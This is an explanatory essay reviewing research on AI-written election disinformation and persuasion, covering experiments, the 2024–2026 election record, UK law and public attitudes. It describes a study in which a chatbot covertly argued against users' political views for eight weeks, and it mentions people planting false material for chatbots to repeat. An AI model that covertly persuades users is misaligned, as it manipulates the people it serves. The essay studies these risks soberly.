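AI may even be more persuasive when people recognise it as AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. The topics were trivial, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling messages about public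 policy as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

These findings don't transfer directly to the posts and replies in DisElect, because conversation is more persuasive than a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a fixed AI-written message, and that the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. Judging by the published differences, the fixed messages still moved opinion by about 7 points. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found language models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. But people in such experiments, unlike a propagandist's audience, have agreed to pay attention.

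When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under more ordinary conditions by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

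The users in this experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot but weren't told its purpose. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the open conversation was devoted to the policy, while the chatbot with the hidden purpose could argue only after a user mentioned the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument.

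## Policy conclusions, public attitudes to AI and the record of elections

Williams and colleagues think it unlikely that developers can make models fully safe against information operations by changing the models alone, for example by training them to refuse to write disinformation.

The researchers' main reason is that many of the requests are dual-intent, meaning an honest resident and a propagandist can send the same words. They say refusing all such requests could be excessive, but complying leaves the models open to misuse.

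### Alternatives to refusal

One alternative is to look at many requests together. A customer might ask a model for 400 complaints about the same four false stories, half left-wing and half right-wing, set in 50 different towns. The whole set looks like a campaign, even though no single request is proof of one. Social media platforms can similarly look for accounts that post in coordination. Williams and colleagues note that AI providers and platforms already do some of this.

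They also stress that open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones, which run only on a company's servers, both complied with a wide range of requests. They present this as evidence against the common worry that open models are more dangerous, but the finding covers only compliance. A developer can search for patterns only in the requests it receives, and it receives none from a propagandist who runs Llama 3 on a private computer. If detection is the better safeguard, open models do pose an extra problem, and the platforms have to deal with it.

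The other proposal is education for users and institutions, including "AI literacy" for the public. The researchers don't say what people should learn. In their own experiments, having a degree made no detectable difference to how often people mistook AI text for human writing, so general education may not help much. Practice with language models might, since frequent ChatGPT users were very good at spotting AI text in a later study. But recognising AI text doesn't tell a reader whether it is true, since many honest people use AI to write.

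Williams and colleagues also warn that models could lose public trust if they keep refusing to write from one political side. Three models refused more often with right-wing personas. The warning is a prediction, because the researchers did not measure trust. Their discussion proposes no specific law.

### The cost comparison

The study's abstract states that language models can produce this content "at far lower costs than traditional methods". To support this, Williams and colleagues priced a supply of ten news articles a day, or about 300 a month:

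| Source of the articles | Cost per month | Cost per article |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned from a Chinese content service | $4,500 | $15 |
| Llama 3, on a rented machine | $9 | 3 cents |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, through Google's service | $0.30 | 0.1 cents |

Smaller models that run on an ordinary computer could bring the cost close to zero. The $15 price comes from a 2017 report by the security company Trend Micro and was for an article of 500 to 800 words. The researchers call the comparison simplified and limit it to news articles.

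Besides text, an information operation needs accounts that platforms don't delete, a way to reach readers, and people to check the output and avoid detection. The cost comparison includes none of these. It is also based on full-length articles, whereas models in the study were asked for only the first two sentences of each news item, so the experiments don't show that an 800-word article costing 0.1 cents would pass as human-written.

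Writing was also fairly cheap to begin with. A state that can pay hundreds of staff would hardly notice a saving of $4,500 a month, though a lone activist might. The Russian operation of 2016 published only about two and a half items a week per staff member. Unless that count leaves out a lot of their output, the staff probably spent most of their time on something other than writing.

### What happened in the elections of 2024 and 2025

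The many elections of 2024 were a chance to test whether cheap AI text was enough to swing results. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, looked for examples in a series of reports. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that CETaS had found AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections held between January 2023 and its first report in May 2024.

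CETaS then followed the summer's European campaigns. It concluded that AI disinformation had no meaningful effect on the results in Britain, France or the European Parliament, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). It counted 16 viral cases in the British general election and, according to Europarabct, 11 in the French and European elections combined.

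The US presidential campaign had far more cases, though CETaS called the volume "relatively moderate", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. Stockwell (2025), the lead author of the American report, summarises the findings in *Lessons learned*. The cases included networks of AI-run accounts posing as US voters, fabricated celebrity endorsements and material meant to discredit candidates. The researchers again found no evidence of a measurable effect on the result.

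This is reassuring about viral fakes, but less so about the kind of operation that DisElect imitates. A count of viral cases includes deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people) that spread widely and that journalists expose, but it would probably miss several hundred dull posts by invented residents, especially if they passed as human. Stockwell also argues that researchers urgently need better access to platforms' data to assess the most serious attempts to target voters, which suggests that CETaS lacked some of the data it needed.

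Text-based operations have taken place. The University at Buffalo describes a network of 171 fake accounts, generated with ChatGPT, that promoted one party and smeared the opposition leader in Ghana's 2024 election. Williams and colleagues cite a Russian bot farm that US authorities disrupted and a network supporting Rwanda's ruling party. These cases confirm that propagandists want the tools, but provide little evidence of whether the tools influence voters. CREST's *Disinformation*, a British review of the year of elections, found little direct evidence that information operations have effects, though it noted that hardly anyone has studied them in conflict settings.

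By late 2025 the threats had become more varied. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes AI-assisted financial scams, attempts to lower turnout, and fakes that are harder to debunk. Some political parties made matters worse, as did people who planted false material for chatbots to pick up and repeat. The attempts to lower turnout are the closest real counterpart to the DisElect prompts about false polling dates and places.

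### The argument that production was never the obstacle

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that the quiet outcome of the 2024 elections was predictable. They challenge the idea that cheaper and more convincing text makes disinformation more dangerous.

They point out that extra false content can do harm only if people see it and are persuaded by it. The first condition is the main bottleneck, because voters have limited time, already face more messages than they can read, and mostly get their news from a few sources they trust. The internet already holds plenty of poor-quality material that hardly anyone notices. On this view, demand from a small group who look for stories that suit their outlook drives the consumption of falsehoods, and there is no reason to think AI would increase that demand.

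Better quality doesn't make disinformation much more persuasive. A photograph with a false caption is often enough to convince people who want to believe it. The source also matters more than the quality, so a poor phone video shared by the BBC has far more influence than a high-quality one shared by an ordinary user.

On persuasion, Simon and Altay draw on a long record of disappointing campaigns. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on how favourably people saw the candidates.

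If this is right, the British study measured willing writers and plausible text, neither of which was ever scarce. The argument gives strong reason to doubt that AI-written posts will change many votes, but weaker reason to dismiss false information about voting. Someone who reads that the local election has been postponed by a week can miss it without changing any political opinion. There may also be little other information about local voting arrangements, and the essay accepts that AI content could have more influence in such conditions. Simon and Altay reply that it is still unclear why an AI-written falsehood would do better there than an ordinary one. That seems fair for a single post, but an operator who wants a different false notice for each of 50 towns would save a lot of work with AI.

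The point about trusted sources is also less secure than it looks, because information operations partly aim to manufacture such sources, for example a neighbour with a believable profile whose posts other neighbours appear to endorse. Williams and colleagues showed that models can write the text for this, but did not test whether readers trust the result.

Simon and Altay also wrote before the largest experiments on persuasive chatbots. But the people in those experiments had agreed to pay attention, so the results don't show that a propagandist could get people's attention in the first place.

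### AI-made advertising in the 2026 US midterms

American campaigns used AI on a much larger scale in 2026. In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, written for the journalism site Nieman Lab, Deck (2026) reports that this total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies campaigns spent at most about $62,000 in 2024, so the ratio mainly reflects a tiny starting point. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

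The totals depend on which ads researchers manage to identify. For *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project team searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, followed news reports and looked for AI imagery in its own monitoring. By early September it had found 164 ads with just under $80 million spent on them, up from 33 ads and about $20 million in May. The team calls this an undercount because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI, and 69% of the ads it found had no disclaimer. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported a similar share, over 70%, for campaign videos in October.

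Some of the ads put real candidates in invented scenes. PolitiFact describes six ads from a group called Citizens for Sanity that used a lifelike imitation of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, to mock him, but he still won. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reports that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

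An election result can't establish the headline's claim that the ads didn't sway voters. The side that bought most of the AI ads did badly, but it might have done worse without them. To find out, someone would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see the ads. The midterms are also indirect evidence about DisElect, because they involved paid advertisements rather than covert posts by fake citizens. They do illustrate that the cost comparison leaves out the expense of reaching an audience. The $187 million went on promoting the ads, and promotion still has to be paid for however cheaply AI can make an advertisement.

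### What British law covers

The Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's main law on harmful online content, doesn't ban disinformation as such. Section 179, one of the two provisions that come closest, makes it an offence to send a message that the sender knows to be false, without reasonable excuse, intending to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to its likely audience. Someone who invents a false polling date intends to stop people from voting, which doesn't obviously count as either kind of harm.

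The other provision concerns foreign interference, an offence under the National Security Act 2023. It can cover a person who uses misrepresentation, on behalf of a foreign power, to influence how people take part in British politics. The Online Safety Act lists this as a priority offence, so platforms must assess the risk of such content and take proportionate steps against it. This duty could cover posts that a Russian operation generated with the DisElect prompts, but it would not cover identical posts from a British activist acting for domestic reasons.

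Election law already prohibits some disinformation. Since the Elections Act 2022, the offence of undue influence has included acts designed to deceive voters about the administration of an election, which should cover a false polling date. The Representation of the People Act 1983 prohibits false statements about a candidate's character or conduct that aim to affect the result. The fact-checking charity Full Fact objects that this law dates from the era of printed leaflets and doesn't explicitly address cloned voices or synthetic video. In 2025 the MP George Freeman went to the police about a deepfake that showed him defecting to Reform UK, but it reportedly did not meet the test for a criminal offence. False text is closer to what the 1983 Act was written to cover, although the police would still have to identify who was behind an anonymous account.

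The Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, began a pilot before the May 2026 elections to detect deepfakes that mislead voters about the electoral process or falsely depict candidates. The pilot monitors audio and video, so it does not cover written posts like those in DisElect. Experts and politicians told PoliticsHome that the danger had shifted from a single viral deepfake to large volumes of synthetic content.

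CETaS has recommended much more than the election study does. None of the six authors of its report on the US election worked on Williams's study. As Stockwell sets out, CETaS wants a code of conduct on disinformation from the regulator Ofcom, guidance for parties on using AI in campaigns, and digital records showing the origin of government content. It would also require platforms to share data on harmful disinformation campaigns with trusted researchers. The two groups agree most on education. CETaS calls for nationwide digital literacy programmes, compulsory in schools, but acknowledges that very few people have used the resources already available.

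### What the British public thinks of AI

Many people in Britain seem to want stronger action against false information in elections. Full Fact cites a 2024 Electoral Commission survey in which 76% considered the response inadequate and 5% thought it sufficient.

The most detailed evidence on AI in general comes from *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers questioned 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel in October and November 2024. Of these, 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62% in the previous survey in 2022. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 88% thought it important that the government or regulators should be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious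 harm.

The two surveys differ slightly. Modhvadia, in *How do people feel about AI?*, a presentation with the same title as the report, notes that the first sampled Great Britain and the second the whole United Kingdom. Northern Ireland has less than 3% of the UK's population, so adding it could explain at most about one point of the ten-point rise. The first survey also covered 17 uses of AI and the second only eight, which may have affected how people answered. Respondents who wanted "laws and regulation" did not necessarily support any particular rule. Neither list of uses included writing election disinformation, so the surveys don't show what people would want done about it.

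These surveys are not Williams's work. Roshni Modhvadia, Tvesha Sippy, Octavia Field Reid and Helen Margetts wrote the second. Sippy also co-wrote the election study, as did Florence Enock, whom Modhvadia acknowledges in a presentation.

In *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) used the second survey to compare the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third. For each use of AI, they subtracted each person's level of concern from the benefit they saw in it, giving a score between −3 and +3. The right was more positive about most uses. The widest gap was over assessing people's eligibility for welfare, which scored −0.6 on the left and +0.2 on the right. Both sides gave driverless cars −0.7. Most of the differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skills, but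 they were fairly small.

Support for regulation was equally high on the left and the right. In the United States, by contrast, earlier research found that conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose government oversight of it. A British government that regulated AI would therefore not obviously be siding with the left or the right.

The scores for language models are also relevant to the warning about one-sided refusals. The average was +0.3 on the left and +0.4 on the right, so right-wing respondents showed no sign in late 2024 of having lost faith in the technology. But Sippy and colleagues asked about language models in general, and only 40% of the public had used one, so few respondents are likely to have asked a chatbot for a right-wing post and been refused.
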